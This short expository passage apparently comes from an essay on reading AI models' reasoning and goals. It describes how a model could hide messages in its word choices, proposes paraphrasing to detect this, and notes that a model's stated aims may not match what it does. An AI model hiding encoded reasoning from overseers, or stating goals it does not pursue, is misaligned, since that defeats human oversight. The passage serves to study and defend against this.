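Words can also carry more than their ordinary meaning. If a model chooses between two equivalent words 20 times, its choices could encode any of $2^{20}$, or about a million, messages. Having another system paraphrase the text before the model continues would destroy such a code. If performance then dropped, that would suggest the model had been using something besides the ordinary meaning.

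Aims are again the hardest to read. A model can state a goal, such as "I will go to the pantry to catch the mouse," because similar sentences earned reward in training. An observer still has to check whether the agent goes to the pantry when the mouse is somewhere else.
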